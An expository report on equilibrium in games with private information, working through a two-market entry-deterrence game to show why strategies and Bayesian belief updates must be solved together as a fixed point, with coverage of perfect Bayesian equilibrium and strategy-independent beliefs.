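# Equilibrium strategies that determine their own belief updates, and why they are found as fixed points

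## Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium in games with private information

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's, or player's, result depends on what the others choose. In games with private information, also called games of incomplete information, the players know different things. For example, a firm knows its own costs while its rivals must guess them, and a card player sees only their own hand. When such a game runs over several periods, players can learn about each other by watching what the others do. A firm that cuts its prices in one town may have low costs, or it may want competitors in the next town to think it does.

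An observer who sees the price cut has to interpret it by considering which firms would have made it. If only low-cost firms cut prices, the cut shows that the firm has low costs, but if all firms do, it carries no information. The observer's conclusion therefore depends on the firm's strategy, and the firm's choice of strategy depends on what the observer will conclude. A solution of the game is a fixed point because the strategy and the conclusion must each be right given the other.

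### An entry game

A small market-entry game illustrates strategies, beliefs and equilibrium with private information. It is a two-market version of a model that Kreps and Wilson (1982) built in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* to explain why a firm might fight a price war that loses it money. An incumbent firm operates in two markets. In the first, an entrant decides whether to enter or stay out. If it enters, the incumbent either fights or accommodates it (shares the market peacefully). A different entrant, which has seen what happened in the first market, then faces the same choice in the second, and the incumbent again responds if it enters. The incumbent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two markets.

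| What happens in a market | Payoff to a weak incumbent | Payoff to that market's entrant |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 2 | 0 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates | 0 | 0.5 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | −0.5 |

These are the payoffs of a weak incumbent. With probability 0.2 the incumbent is strong instead, and a strong incumbent always fights. In Kreps and Wilson's model, it fights because it gets 0 from fighting an entrant and −1 from accommodating one. Here, the rules of the game require it to fight. The incumbent knows whether it is weak or strong, but the entrants know only the probability.

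The incumbent has two possible *types*, weak and strong. A player's type, written x, is whatever that player knows privately, such as a cost or a preference. The *prior* is the probability distribution over types before anyone has moved, here 0.2 on strong and 0.8 on weak. This way of modelling ignorance goes back to John Harsanyi. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* deals with players who are unsure about one another's payoffs, available strategies or information. Each player has a probability distribution over the possibilities, and for most of the work Harsanyi assumed that all these distributions derive from a single basic one. The same assumption holds in the entry game, where both entrants start with a probability of 0.2 that the incumbent is strong.

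### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

A *strategy* is a complete plan that gives an action for every situation in which the player might have to move and for every type the player might be. "If weak, fight in the first market and accommodate in the second" is a strategy for the incumbent. A *mixed strategy* leaves some of the choice to chance. For example, a weak incumbent might fight the first entrant with probability one half. In Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), a player who mixes draws one whole plan at random. In games that unfold over time, it is more convenient to let the player randomise separately at each move. Kreps and Wilson point out that this loses no generality as long as players remember everything they have seen and done.

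A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. For example, an entrant that is certain of a fight does best to stay out, since staying out yields 0 and entering yields −0.5. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

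In a single market where everyone knows that the incumbent is weak, entry followed by accommodation is a Nash equilibrium. In another Nash equilibrium, the incumbent plans to fight any entrant and the entrant stays out. Staying out is the entrant's best response to the plan, and the plan doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff because the incumbent never has to carry it out. Kreps and Wilson call this equilibrium less plausible because an incumbent faced with actual entry would rather accommodate and get 0 than fight and get −1.

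As Kreps and Wilson (1982) formulated it in *Sequential Equilibria*, *sequential rationality* requires every decision to be part of a strategy that is optimal for the rest of the game, even at points that the players never reach if they follow the equilibrium. This rules out a weak incumbent's plan to fight in a single market, so the only equilibrium left is entry followed by accommodation.

### Fixed points of functions and of set-valued maps

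A *fixed point* of a function f is a value q for which f(q) = q. On a plot of f(q) against q, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the fixed points lie where the graph of f meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. For f(q) = 1 − q/2, this happens at q = 2/3. The function's maximum is at q = 0, and knowing this does not help to find the fixed point.

A player may have several equally good best responses, so we describe them with a *set-valued map*, or *correspondence*, which assigns to each q a set of values instead of a single one. A fixed point is then a q that belongs to its own set. Suppose the set contains only 1 when q is below 0.5, only 0 when q is above 0.5, and every number from 0 to 1 when q is exactly 0.5. The graph runs along the top of the square, drops straight down at 0.5 and continues along the bottom. It crosses the diagonal on the vertical stretch,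 at the fixed point 0.5. Without that stretch, the graph would jump across the diagonal and there would be no fixed point.

When two actions are equally good for a player, every mixed strategy that randomises between them is equally good too. The player's best responses then include every probability of choosing the first action, from 0 to 1, which produces the vertical stretch in the graph of best responses.

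Nash defined equilibrium using lists of strategies, with one strategy for each player. One list "counters" another if each strategy in it is a best response to the other players' strategies in the other list. This gives a correspondence that maps each list to the set of lists that counter it. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point of the correspondence. Nash used a fixed-point theorem for correspondences to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

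### The last market

The second market of the entry game is easy to solve because a weak incumbent has no later entrant to deter. It gets 0 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it accommodates, while a strong incumbent always fights. The second entrant's decision therefore depends only on how likely it thinks the incumbent is to be strong.

Let π stand for this probability, given everything that has happened in the first market. It is an example of a *public belief*, the probability distribution over types that anyone can compute from the publicly observed history. (With two types a single number is enough to describe the distribution.) The second entrant's expected payoff from entering is

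π × (−0.5) + (1 − π) × 0.5 = 0.5 − π,

and staying out gives 0. The entrant therefore enters when π is below 0.5 and stays out when π is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, and entering with any probability whatever is a best response. Plotted against π, the second entrant's best responses have the shape described above, with a line along the top, a vertical drop at 0.5 and a line along the bottom.

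At the prior of 0.2, entry is worth 0.3, so a second entrant that had learned nothing from the first market would enter. A weak incumbent would then get 0 in the second market. It would get 2 if the second entrant's belief had risen above 0.5, so it gains from raising that belief.

### Bayes' rule and the strategy inside it

*Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. When the evidence is an action, the formula needs to know how likely each type was to take it. Let γ(a|x) be the probability that a player of type x takes action a, according to the strategy that observers attribute to that player. If the belief before the action gave type x the probability π(x), the belief afterwards gives it

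π′(x) = π(x) γ(a|x) / (the sum of π(y) γ(a|y) over all types y).

The numerator is the probability that the player is of type x and takes the action, and the denominator is the overall probability of the action. Suppose the incumbent fights in the first market and the second entrant thinks that a weak incumbent fights half the time. The revised probability that the incumbent is strong is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. If the second entrant thinks instead that a weak incumbent never fights, the same fight raises the probability to 1. The two calculations differ only in the strategy that the entrant attributes to a weak incumbent.

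*Belief consistency* requires the beliefs in an equilibrium to follow from the prior and the equilibrium strategies by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule is defined. If weak incumbents fight half the time in equilibrium, a second entrant whose belief stays at 0.2 after a fight violates this requirement.

Bayes' rule gives no answer at an *off-path history*, which is one that has probability zero under the equilibrium strategies. If both weak and strong incumbents are certain to fight the first entrant, then accommodation is off the path, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, uses the example of an entrant that always enters in equilibrium. If it stays out instead, the incumbent cannot use Bayes' rule to infer what kind of entrant it is facing. The incumbent still needs a belief, so that belief has to be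 specified separately.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (PBE) is an assessment, meaning a pair consisting of strategies and beliefs, that meets two requirements. The strategies must be sequentially rational at every history, given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule where it applies.

Rasmusen's example of a university admitting doctoral students shows how to check these conditions. Ten percent of potential applicants love economics and 90 percent hate it, and the university cannot tell which is which. The university and the student each get 20 if it admits a lover and −10 if it admits a hater. A rejected applicant gets −1 for the trouble of applying, and a student who does not apply gets 0. In one PBE, only the lovers apply and the university admits whoever applies. By Bayes' rule, the university believes that every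 applicant is a lover, so admitting them is optimal. Because applicants are admitted, lovers prefer to apply and haters prefer not to.

In another PBE of the same game, nobody applies and the university would reject anyone who did. An application is off the equilibrium path, so Bayes' rule does not determine the university's belief after receiving one. Rasmusen lets the university keep its initial view that the applicant is a hater with probability 0.9. Admission would then be worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7, which is worse than the 0 from rejection. Applicants expect to be rejected, so none apply. This equilibrium therefore depends on what the university would believe after an application that never occurs.

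Game theorists differ on how much freedom a definition should leave for beliefs off the equilibrium path. Kreps and Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* restricts them. Like a PBE, it requires sequentially rational strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987) summarise its restriction on beliefs in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. The definition uses strategies that give every action some positive probability, so nothing is off the path and Bayes' rule applies everywhere. A belief is admissible if it is the limit of the beliefs computed along some sequence of these strategies that approaches the equilibrium strategies.

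In the entry game, this determines the belief after an unexpected accommodation. Suppose a weak incumbent that is supposed to fight accommodates by mistake with a small probability ε. The rules make a strong incumbent fight, so only weak incumbents accommodate, and the probability that an accommodating incumbent is strong is 0 for every ε and in the limit. In Kreps and Wilson's full model, the strong incumbent does have a choice, so either type could accommodate by mistake. They set the belief to 0 there as well, but call this "somewhat arbitrary" because certain other beliefs would support the same behaviour. That behaviour would change if the next entrants took accommodation as a sign of strength, because a weak incumbent would then stop fighting.

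Constructing these sequences is laborious. Rasmusen drops the condition for the rest of his book because he thinks it adds more difficulty than usefulness. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Watson (2025) reports that applied economists rarely use it either, partly for the same reason and partly because many of their models have infinitely many actions, and sequential equilibrium is not defined for such models. They use PBE, but don't quite agree on its definition. In lecture slides also titled *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) calls the situation a "mess" and says that no version of the concept is universally accepted.

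Definitions of PBE differ on where Bayes' rule applies. Suppose that in some equilibrium of the entry game the first entrant stays out, so everything that could follow its entry is off the path. Under what Watson calls weak PBE, Bayes' rule applies only on the path, and the second entrant may believe anything after seeing a fight. The definition in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) is stricter. It covers games with finitely many stages and actions, in which everyone observes all actions and the players' types are independent, and it applies Bayes' rule from each stage to the next even after an unexpected action. It also allows only a player's own actions to change beliefs about that player's type. The first entrant knows nothing about the incumbent, so its unexpected entry leaves the belief at 0.2. The second entrant then updates that belief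 after the incumbent's reply, using the incumbent's strategy. This report uses PBE in the stricter sense from here on, because it suits games in which players revise a public belief after every action.

### The circular requirement

Beliefs are derived from strategies, which must in turn be optimal given those beliefs, so neither can be worked out before the other. The second entrant's belief after a fight depends on how often a weak incumbent fights in the first market. How often a weak incumbent should fight depends on whether a fight will keep the second entrant out, which depends on whether the entrant's belief ends up above or below 0.5. Battigalli therefore calls all beliefs after the initial ones endogenous, meaning that the analyst has to solve for them, and Rasmusen concludes that strategies alone can no longer define an equilibrium. Rasmusen advises the modeller to pick a plausible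 set of strategies, add the beliefs, and test whether anyone would want to change strategy. To do this, the modeller derives the beliefs that a strategy generates, then finds the set of strategies that are optimal under those beliefs. The original strategy is part of an equilibrium if it belongs to that set.

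## When a strategy enters the belief update and when it does not

Bayes' rule uses a strategy only to compare how likely different types were to take the observed action. To see this, write the rule for a type x and again for another type y, and divide one equation by the other. The denominator is the same in both and cancels:

π′(x) / π′(y) = [π(x) / π(y)] × [γ(a|x) / γ(a|y)].

The left side gives the odds of x against y after the action, and the first factor on the right gives the odds before it. The strategy appears only in the second factor, the *likelihood ratio*.

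In the entry game, the incumbent is strong with probability 0.2, so the odds start at 1 to 4. Suppose the second entrant thinks that a weak incumbent fights a quarter of the time. A strong one always fights, so the likelihood ratio after a fight is 1/0.25 = 4. The odds become even, and the probability of a strong incumbent rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If weak incumbents always fight, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.2. An action leaves the belief unchanged whenever all types take it at the same rate, whether that rate is 90 percent or 10 percent.

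When the likelihood ratio is 1, a fight leaves the entrant's belief unchanged, but this result still depends on the strategy. The fight is uninformative only because the entrant assumes that weak incumbents always fight, and under another strategy it would be informative. Beliefs are independent of the strategy only if the update is the same for every strategy the player might use.

### A single decision-maker with a hidden state

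This independence holds in a *partially observed Markov decision process*, a problem in which one agent acts repeatedly on a system whose state it cannot see. For example, an engineer looks after a machine that may have a hidden fault, and test readings give imperfect information about the fault. The engineer's *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from past readings and actions.

Suppose the engineer orders a repair. The policy can use only what the engineer has observed so far, so given those observations, a repair is just as likely if the machine is sound as if it is faulty. The likelihood ratio of the action is therefore 1 under every policy. The repair still changes the belief because it changes the machine. If the probability of a fault was 0.3 and repairs remove 90 percent of faults, the probability falls to 0.03 under any policy. The next test reading changes it again, through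 likelihoods that depend on the test's accuracy. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) similarly proves that, for the joint state of a system and a model of it, neither the probability distribution over states nor the function that updates it depends on the control strategy.

The agent can therefore separate estimation from choice. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes this *separation principle* in terms of two functions. The first turns the observations into a probability distribution over states, and the second turns that distribution into an action. Ordinary dynamic programming finds the second function. It starts in the last period, finds the best action for every possible belief and records the expected payoff. Those payoffs become the continuation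 values for the period before. Each step is a maximisation, because the agent can work out how any action would change the belief without knowing the rest of the policy. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) traces this use of beliefs in place of full histories to work from the 1960s and 1970s.

In the entry game, by contrast, the incumbent's action can depend on something the observers cannot see, so the likelihood ratio need not be 1.

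### Games with strategy-independent beliefs

Some games with private information nevertheless have beliefs that do not depend on strategies. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, divide what each player knows into common information, which all players have, and private information. The public belief is then a distribution over the state of the system and everyone's private information. With two players, its general update rule is

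π′ = F(π, γ¹, γ², z),

where γ¹ and γ² are the players' partial strategies for the period (rules that give an action for each piece of private information) and z is whatever has just become public. The assumption of *strategy-independent beliefs* reduces this to π′ = F(π, z). Stated exactly, if two pairs of strategies both give a public history positive probability, the belief after that history must be the same under both.

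Several kinds of games satisfy the assumption:

| Setting | Why the strategy drops out |
|---|---|
| Every observation and action becomes public one period later | Once everyone knows what a player saw, the player's action adds nothing |
| Everyone sees a global state and all past actions. Each player's private local state depends only on the previous global state, the previous actions and chance | An action may reveal an old local state, but old local states do not help to predict new ones |
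| No action influences the state, and the common information does not include actions | Nobody learns anything from actions |
| Only one player influences the state. That player's actions are public, and the player has no private information | The public actions cannot depend on anything hidden |

The second row has a simple counterpart in games where types change over time. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, let a player's type move from x to x⁺ with probability Q(x⁺|x, a). The updated belief is

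π′(x⁺) = (the sum of π(x) γ(a|x) Q(x⁺|x, a) over all x) / (the sum of π(x) γ(a|x) over all x).

If the new type does not depend on the old one, Q is the same for every x and factors out of the sum. The two sums then cancel, leaving Q(x⁺|a), which does not depend on the strategy. Vasal and colleagues mention an industry model in which firms privately learn their set-up costs and scrap values but draw new ones every period. A firm's action may reveal its current cost, but that does not help predict its next one.

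Nayyar and colleagues note that the assumption also fails if players share information with a delay of more than one period. With a delay of two periods, each player has to estimate the other's unseen action from the last period, which requires assuming something about the other's strategy. Beliefs can therefore depend on strategies through hidden actions as well as visible ones.

### Solving such a game backward

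To exploit the assumption, Nayyar and colleagues replace each player with a "virtual player" who sees only the common information. The virtual player chooses a partial strategy, which the real player applies to the private information. The possible behaviour is unchanged, so every Nash equilibrium of one game corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the other. But the virtual players all have the same information, so their game is one of symmetric information.

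In such games, theorists often look for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which strategies depend on the past only through a current state and form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards. Here the public belief can serve as the state, since both virtual players can compute it without knowing each other's strategies. If one uses only the belief, the other loses nothing by doing the same. For the real players, this gives a *common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which each player acts on the public belief and their own private information.

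The procedure starts in the last period. For each possible belief, it finds an equilibrium of a game in which everyone moves once, and it records each player's expected cost, which players in this model minimise. It then moves back one period, adds the recorded costs to that period's costs, and solves another one-period game for each belief.

An example from Nayyar and colleagues has two periods and a state that is either 0 or 1. Player 1 sees the state, and player 2 gets a signal that is wrong one time in three. Everything they have seen and done becomes public a period later. In the second period, it is an equilibrium for both to choose action 1 regardless of what they see. Player 1's expected cost is then the probability that the second-period state is 1, and player 2's is 0. That probability depends on the first-period state and actions, which are public by then. It is 3/5 if the two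 actions differed, 3/4 if they matched in state 0, and 1/2 if they matched in state 1.

We can find these three numbers before solving for the first-period strategies. Adding them to player 1's first-period costs gives a one-period game, and in one equilibrium of that game each player chooses the opposite of what they see. Player 1's action then reveals the state completely. This does not affect the second period, because the state becomes public anyway.

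The players' strategies must still be best responses to each other in every one-period game, so the procedure does involve fixed points, of the kind that Nash studied, with the beliefs given in advance. Nash's theorem guarantees one in every finite one-period game, so finite games with strategy-independent beliefs always have an equilibrium of this type. The method also saves work, because the number of one-period games grows at most exponentially with the number of periods, while the number of complete strategies grows doubly exponentially. In the example, the second period has only three possible beliefs.

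According to *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026), this structure eliminates incentives for *signalling*, the use of actions to convey private information, truthfully or not. Backward recursion is also possible when beliefs depend on strategies, but each step must then determine the strategy and the update together.

### Linear-Gaussian games

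*Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to games in which states and actions are numbers or vectors. The state responds linearly to the players' actions, and each player observes a linear function of the state, with normally distributed noise in both the state and the observations. If beliefs are strategy-independent, the public belief is always a normal distribution. The players can compute its covariance at every step in advance, so they only have to track its mean.

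Gupta and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, there is exactly one common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium if three conditions hold. First, common information must only grow, and private information must evolve by fixed rules. Second, beliefs must not depend on the players' strategies. Third, the players' actions must not interact too strongly in any period.

The last condition is easiest to see when each action is a single number. A player's best action is then a linear function of the action they expect from the other, and the product of the two slopes must be less than 1 in absolute value. Suppose both slopes are 0.5. If one player's action changes by 1, the other's best response changes by 0.5, and the first player's best response to that changes by 0.25. The adjustments shrink toward zero, so only one pair of actions can be mutually optimal. When actions are vectors,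 the condition limits the size of a matrix that replaces the product of the slopes. The equilibrium strategies are linear functions of the players' information, plus constants. Solving a set of linear equations in each period is enough to find them.

The theorem does not rule out other Nash equilibria. Gupta and colleagues give a two-period example in which player 2 learns what player 1 saw and did in the first period. Player 2 can then add a penalty to the second-period action, equal to λ times the gap between player 1's actual action and the one the equilibrium prescribes. Every value of λ except one gives a Nash equilibrium, but only λ = 0 gives the Markov perfect one. The penalty resembles the weak incumbent's plan to fight in a single market. Carrying it out would raise player 2's own expected cost, but in equilibrium the gap is zero, so there is no penalty. It still changes the result,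 because the first-period strategies depend on λ. At very large values of λ, player 2's expected cost is about 2.0 instead of 2.1, while player 1's is about 2.2 instead of 1.8.

If the players cannot see each other's actions, the same game has only one Nash equilibrium, even though beliefs now depend on the players' strategies. A game can therefore have a unique equilibrium without satisfying the assumption that beliefs are strategy-independent.

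### Types that do not affect their owner's payoff

Some games in which the strategy can enter the belief update also have a solution in which it does not. In one such class of games, types are independent across players and *uncontrolled*, meaning that no action influences how they change. Each player's payoff may depend on the other players' types but not on the player's own. Vasal and colleagues point out that these games have a solution that is type-independent and myopic, meaning that all types of a player act alike and players consider only their current payoffs.

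Suppose observers ignore actions when they update their beliefs. If later play depends only on beliefs, an action now has no effect on the future, so only the current payoff matters. This payoff is the same for all of a player's types, so an action that is best for one type is best for all, and they can all choose it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the observers were right to ignore the action. If they see an action that no type was supposed to take, Bayes' rule does not apply and they can keep their old belief. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) proves a version of this result that also covers games in which players move one after another.

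In *cheap talk*, one player sends costless messages to another. For example, an adviser might know which of two investments is better and earn a flat fee whatever the client does. In one equilibrium, the adviser always recommends the first investment and the client ignores the advice. It is also an equilibrium for the adviser to recommend the better investment and the client to follow the advice, since the adviser has nothing to gain from lying. The recommendation's likelihood ratio is 1 in the first equilibrium but not in the second, so this game does not have strategy-independent beliefs.

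### A test for the loop

To test whether a model contains the loop between strategies and beliefs, we can take a public history that two different strategies could both have produced and compute the public belief under each strategy. If the two beliefs agree for every such history and pair of strategies, we can work out the beliefs before the strategies, and there is no loop.

If they differ somewhere, the next step is to check whether the private information can still affect anyone's payoff. Ouyang and colleagues point out that information affecting only its owner's future payoff may still matter to observers, because it helps them predict what the owner will do. If the information affects nobody's payoff from the next period on, no signalling occurs, though players might still use it to coordinate, which can create additional equilibria. If it affects someone's payoff, the loop is present,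 although there may also be a solution in which all types act alike.

In the entry game, a fight leaves the belief at 0.2 if weak incumbents always fight and raises it to 0.5 if they fight a quarter of the time. The incumbent's type also determines how it will respond to the second entrant, so the loop is present. The loop would disappear if a regulator published the incumbent's type after the first market, because the belief would then become 0 or 1 under either strategy. It would also disappear if the incumbent's type were drawn again for the second market, because the belief would return to 0.2. In both cases, a weak incumbent would accommodate the first entrant because fighting it could not deter the second.

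## Why a best response alone does not identify the strategy

In the first market of the entry game, fighting lowers a weak incumbent's payoff by 1 but may keep the second entrant out, which is worth 2. Whether fighting keeps the second entrant out depends on the strategy that entrant believes the incumbent is using.

Suppose the first entrant has entered. Let y be the probability that a weak incumbent fights, and let ŷ be what the second entrant thinks y is. The *conjectured strategy* is the one that observers use in Bayes' rule. Here, that strategy is to fight with probability ŷ if weak and with certainty if strong.

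### The first market of the entry game

An incumbent that accommodates reveals that it is weak, since a strong one always fights. The second entrant then enters, the incumbent accommodates again, and its total payoff is 0. If the incumbent fights instead, the second entrant's belief that it is strong becomes

π′ = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8ŷ).

The second entrant stays out if this is above 0.5, which happens when ŷ is below 0.25.

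| Conjecture ŷ | Belief after a fight | Second entrant's response | Weak incumbent's total payoff from fighting | Weak incumbent's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stays out | −1 + 2 = 1 | Fight |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | Stays out | −1 + 2 = 1 | Fight |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Indifferent | Between −1 and 1 | Depends on how often the second entrant stays out |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Enters | −1 + 0 = −1 | Accommodate |
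| 1 | 0.2 | Enters | −1 + 0 = −1 | Accommodate |

One way to look for an equilibrium is to guess a strategy, find the best response to it, and use that as the next guess. If the second entrant thinks that weak incumbents never fight, it takes a fight as proof of strength and stays out, so a weak incumbent should always fight. But if the second entrant expects weak incumbents always to fight, it learns nothing from a fight and comes in anyway, so a weak incumbent should accommodate. The guessed probability that a weak incumbent fights therefore alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

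The only value that can be consistent is 0.25. At that conjecture, a fight raises the belief to exactly 0.5 and the second entrant is indifferent. If it stays out with probability s, fighting gives a weak incumbent −1 + 2s in total. This equals the 0 from accommodating when s is one half, and then fighting with probability 0.25 is a best response. (With any other s, the incumbent would strictly prefer one of the two actions and there would be no solution.)

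We can check each player's decision in turn:

- The second entrant, after a fight, gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it is willing to do each half the time.
- A weak incumbent gets −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 from fighting and 0 from accommodating, so it is willing to fight a quarter of the time.
- The first entrant faces a fight with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Its expected payoff from entering is 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it enters.

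Kreps and Wilson's formula for any number of markets gives the same answer. When the current belief p is below c, the belief at which the next entrant is indifferent, a weak incumbent fights with probability (1 − c)p / ((1 − p)c). With p = 0.2 and c = 0.5, this is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

### What determines the probability of fighting

Maximisation alone cannot determine that the incumbent fights with probability 0.25. If the second entrant conjectures any other probability, the incumbent's best response is either never to fight or always to fight. If the conjecture is 0.25 and the second entrant stays out half the time, the incumbent's expected payoff is 0 whatever its probability of fighting, so 0.9 is as good a response as 0.25. Belief consistency rules out 0.9, because the second entrant's conjecture would be wrong if weak incumbents fought that often.

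In this game, a weak incumbent's probability of fighting depends on the second entrant's payoffs and not on the incumbent's own cost of fighting, as long as a fight is worth its cost when it keeps the entrant out. If fighting costs the incumbent 1.5 instead of 1, it still fights a quarter of the time, but the second entrant now has to stay out with probability 0.75 to keep the incumbent indifferent. If the cost is 1 again but the second entrant gains 0.75 from an accommodated entry instead of 0.5, the entrant is indifferent at a belief of 0.6. A weak incumbent then has to fight only one time in six for a fight to raise the belief that far.

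The solution is therefore easier to find by working backwards. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) first find the belief after a fight that makes the incumbent indifferent, then use Bayes' rule to work out how often a weak incumbent must fight to produce that belief. In the two-market game, a weak incumbent is indifferent only if the second market is worth 1 to it. The market is worth 0 at beliefs below 0.5 and 2 at beliefs above 0.5, so the belief must be exactly 0.5.

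Dilmé and Kolb's model shows that the cycle doesn't come from the second entrant's abrupt change of mind at 0.5. In their game, a noisy public signal about the incumbent's type arrives at the end of every period, so a weak incumbent can no longer be sure how the next entrant will respond to a fight. Suppose we add such a signal to the two-market game, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for a weak incumbent and 1 for a strong one. After a fight, the probability that a weak incumbent faces no second entry now falls smoothly as ŷ rises, from about 0.66 at ŷ = 0.1 to about 0.31 at ŷ = 0.25.

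The incumbent's best response still jumps, from fighting for certain when that probability is above one half to accommodating when it is below. The probability equals one half when ŷ is about 0.15, which is the only consistent value, and repeated best responses cycle between 0 and 1 as before. The second entrant no longer has to randomise, because the signal almost never leaves it exactly indifferent. Weak incumbents fight less often than before because the signal tends to expose them. A fight is worthwhile only if it raises the belief to about 0.62, which requires fewer weak incumbents to fight.

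### The general form

In the original game, a weak incumbent that fights with probability y expects a total payoff of

f(y; ŷ) = y × (−1 + 2s(ŷ)),

where s(ŷ) is the probability that the second entrant stays out after a fight. The incumbent chooses y but has to take ŷ as it finds it. An equilibrium needs a number that is optimal when it also serves as the conjecture.

The same condition applies to a whole partial strategy γ, the rule that gives the probability of each action for each type. If γ̃ is the conjectured partial strategy, the condition is

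γ̃ ∈ argmax over γ of f(γ; γ̃),

where argmax stands for the set of choices that make the function as large as possible. The conjecture γ̃ is a parameter of the player's own objective, and the solution has to equal that parameter.

To write f out, let r(x, a) be the current payoff of a player of type x from action a. Let V(π′, x) be the continuation value, the payoff that this player expects from the next period on when the public belief is π′. If only one player has private information and only that player moves in the period, γ̃ must satisfy the following condition for every type x:

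γ̃(·|x) maximises the sum, over all actions a, of γ(a|x) × [r(x, a) + V(F(π, γ̃, a), x)].

This is the *stage equation*. In the entry game, r is −1 if a weak incumbent fights and 0 if it accommodates. V is 2 at beliefs above 0.5 and 0 at beliefs below 0.5. When several players act at once, each has a stage equation, and the expectation also averages over the other players' types and actions.

The maximisation is over γ, but the update rule F contains γ̃. Each type chooses only its own action probabilities, while F depends on the probabilities for all types because Bayes' rule compares them. Replacing γ̃ with γ in F would give the commitment version, a different problem in which observers update their beliefs using the strategy the player actually chooses.

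Vasal and colleagues explain the form of the equation by asking whether each player faces a *Markov decision process*, a single-agent problem whose state the agent can see. The state would be the public belief together with the player's own type. Each player faces such a process only once the update rule uses a fixed strategy for every player, including the player whose problem we are solving. Until then, the player cannot tell which belief an action will lead to, so the maximisation problem is not well defined.

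The argument for the general form rests on four premises:

| Premise | What follows | In the entry game |
|---|---|---|
| Observers see actions but not types or strategies, so they apply Bayes' rule to a conjectured strategy | The belief after action a is F(π, γ̃, a) | After a fight, the belief is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8ŷ) |
| The player's future payoff depends on the public belief | The player's expected payoff is f(γ; γ̃) | A fight is worth 1 if ŷ is below 0.25 and −1 if it is above |
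| The player chooses optimally, and the conjecture does not respond to the choice | The player maximises f(γ; γ̃) over γ, with γ̃ held fixed | A weak incumbent fights if ŷ is below 0.25 and accommodates if it is above |
| Beliefs are consistent with the strategy that the player actually uses | The chosen γ must equal γ̃ | y = ŷ = 0.25 |

The loop arises only if types are hidden and future payoffs depend on beliefs. If we keep both features but drop the consistency requirement, there are too many solutions. For example, weak incumbents could always fight while the second entrant believed they never did, and a weak incumbent would earn 1 from a mistake the entrant never corrects.

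*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026) makes explicit the premise that the conjecture does not respond to the choice. At least until the game stops, the uninformed player's belief evolves as if the informed player followed the equilibrium strategy, whatever the informed player actually does.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, derive a fixed-point equation of the same kind in a more complicated setting. For example, two agents work on a project with an unknown attribute, and each makes private, noisy observations of it. Each agent has a private belief about the attribute, and there is also a public belief about these private beliefs. To interpret the other's effort, an agent needs a conjecture only about the other's strategy. The agent's own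 strategy enters through the public belief, which determines what the other will infer from the agent's effort. A player therefore needs a conjecture about their own strategy to predict what others will learn from them, though not to learn about the world.

### How the condition differs from an ordinary Nash equilibrium

The stage equation differs from the ordinary Nash equilibrium condition, though both describe fixed points. In the ordinary condition for two players, strategy σ₁ must maximise u₁(τ, σ₂) over all of player 1's strategies τ, and σ₂ must do the same for player 2. Each player's objective contains the other's equilibrium strategy but not their own, so once we fix player 2's strategy, player 1 has an ordinary maximisation to solve. The fixed point arises only because each strategy must be a best response to the other.

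Dilmé and Kolb write an entrant's payoff as a function of the incumbent's reputation and the conjectured probability that a weak incumbent fights. Once we know this conjecture about the incumbent, we can calculate whether the first entrant should enter. The incumbent's objective, however, contains a conjecture about the incumbent itself. After the first entrant comes in, nobody else moves in the first market, and we already know what the second market is worth to the incumbent at every belief other than 0.5. But the incumbent's problem is still not an ordinary maximisation, because we do not know which belief a fight will produce.

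Vasal and colleagues make this distinction when they say that their solution, unlike that of an ordinary best-response equation, is not the outcome of a maximisation. Their public-good example, adapted from a textbook, contains both kinds of condition. In each of two periods, two players simultaneously decide whether to contribute, and each gets 1 if at least one of them does. Contributing costs a low-cost player 0.2 and a high-cost player 1.2. Each player knows only their own cost, and each is high-cost with probability 0.1.

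The second period is the last, so a player's choice there cannot affect later play. A high-cost player does not contribute, and a low-cost player contributes if the probability that the other player will not contribute is greater than 0.2. This condition contains the other player's strategy but not the player's own.

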